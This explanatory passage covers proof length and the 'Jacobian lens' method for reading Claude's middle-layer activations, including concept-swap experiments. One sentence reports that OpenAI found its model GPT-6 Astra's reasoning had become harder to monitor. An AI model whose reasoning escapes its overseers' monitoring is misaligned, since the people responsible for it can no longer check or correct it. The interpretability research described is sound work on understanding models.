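Long proofs can also be shortened. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to cut the Lean version of its claimed proof of the full Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At ten seconds a line, reading nonstop, the first version would take about five and a half years and the second about nine days. This is one blogger's report, but if the figures are right, more than 99% of the original length was unnecessary, and that length was a poor guide to whether people could ever read the proof. Someone who read all of the shorter version might still not understand why the hypothesis is true.

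A brute-force search would eventually find any proof of the hypothesis, so finding one quickly would be an achievement but not a sign of hypercomputation.

### Reading a model's internal activity

The inside of a language model is harder to read than a Lean proof because it consists of numbers rather than statements. The evidence on whether people are getting better at reading models is mixed. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported progress in reading activity inside Claude that never appears in its written output. Two months later, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

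A language model computes a long list of numbers for every token at each layer, and it uses the last layer's list to choose the next token. The lists in the middle layers mean nothing to a human reader. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in these middle lists that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, now or later.

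Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts with a small nudge. If one number in a middle list goes up slightly, how much does each number in the final list change, at this token and at later ones? The answers form a table called a Jacobian matrix. A table from one prompt would mix up the model's general habits with whatever that prompt happened to need, so the researchers averaged over a thousand prompts. For layer ℓ this gives

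Jₗ = average of ∂h(final)/∂h(ℓ),

where h(ℓ) is the list at that layer. To read a new list, they multiply it by Jₗ, rescale the result, and apply W, the table the model itself uses to turn its final list into a score for each token:

word scores = W × rescaled(Jₗ × h(ℓ)).

The words with the highest scores are the reading. In effect, the lens replaces all the remaining layers with one average step.

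In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude answers 8 to the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens partway through. To test whether this was only a by-product, the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", and Claude answered 6. In another test, they replaced "France" with "China" while the model was answering questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The same swap changed all four answers to the correct ones for China.

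The swaps are the best evidence because they show that later steps use the pattern and that its meaning roughly matches the lens's reading. When the researchers removed the most active such patterns throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently, but its success on multi-step problems fell to almost nothing.

Gurnee and colleagues say that the lens handles only concepts that correspond to single tokens, apart from some extensions, and that its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. The patterns it finds account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. The lens also gives words rather than explanations, so a reader who sees "spider" learns which animal the model has arrived at, but not how the network gets from there to 8.

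Anthropic was also studying its own models, but it released its code. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a small reproduction on a model that anyone can download, which makes it less likely that the method works only on Claude.

These models are ordinary programs and show no sign of hypercomputation. People find them hard to understand because they contain billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Better techniques can reduce that difficulty. Many of the readings come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, about nine months before the paper came out. An older technique produced only gibberish from a model's earlier layers, and someone who relied on it could have concluded that those layers held nothing readable.
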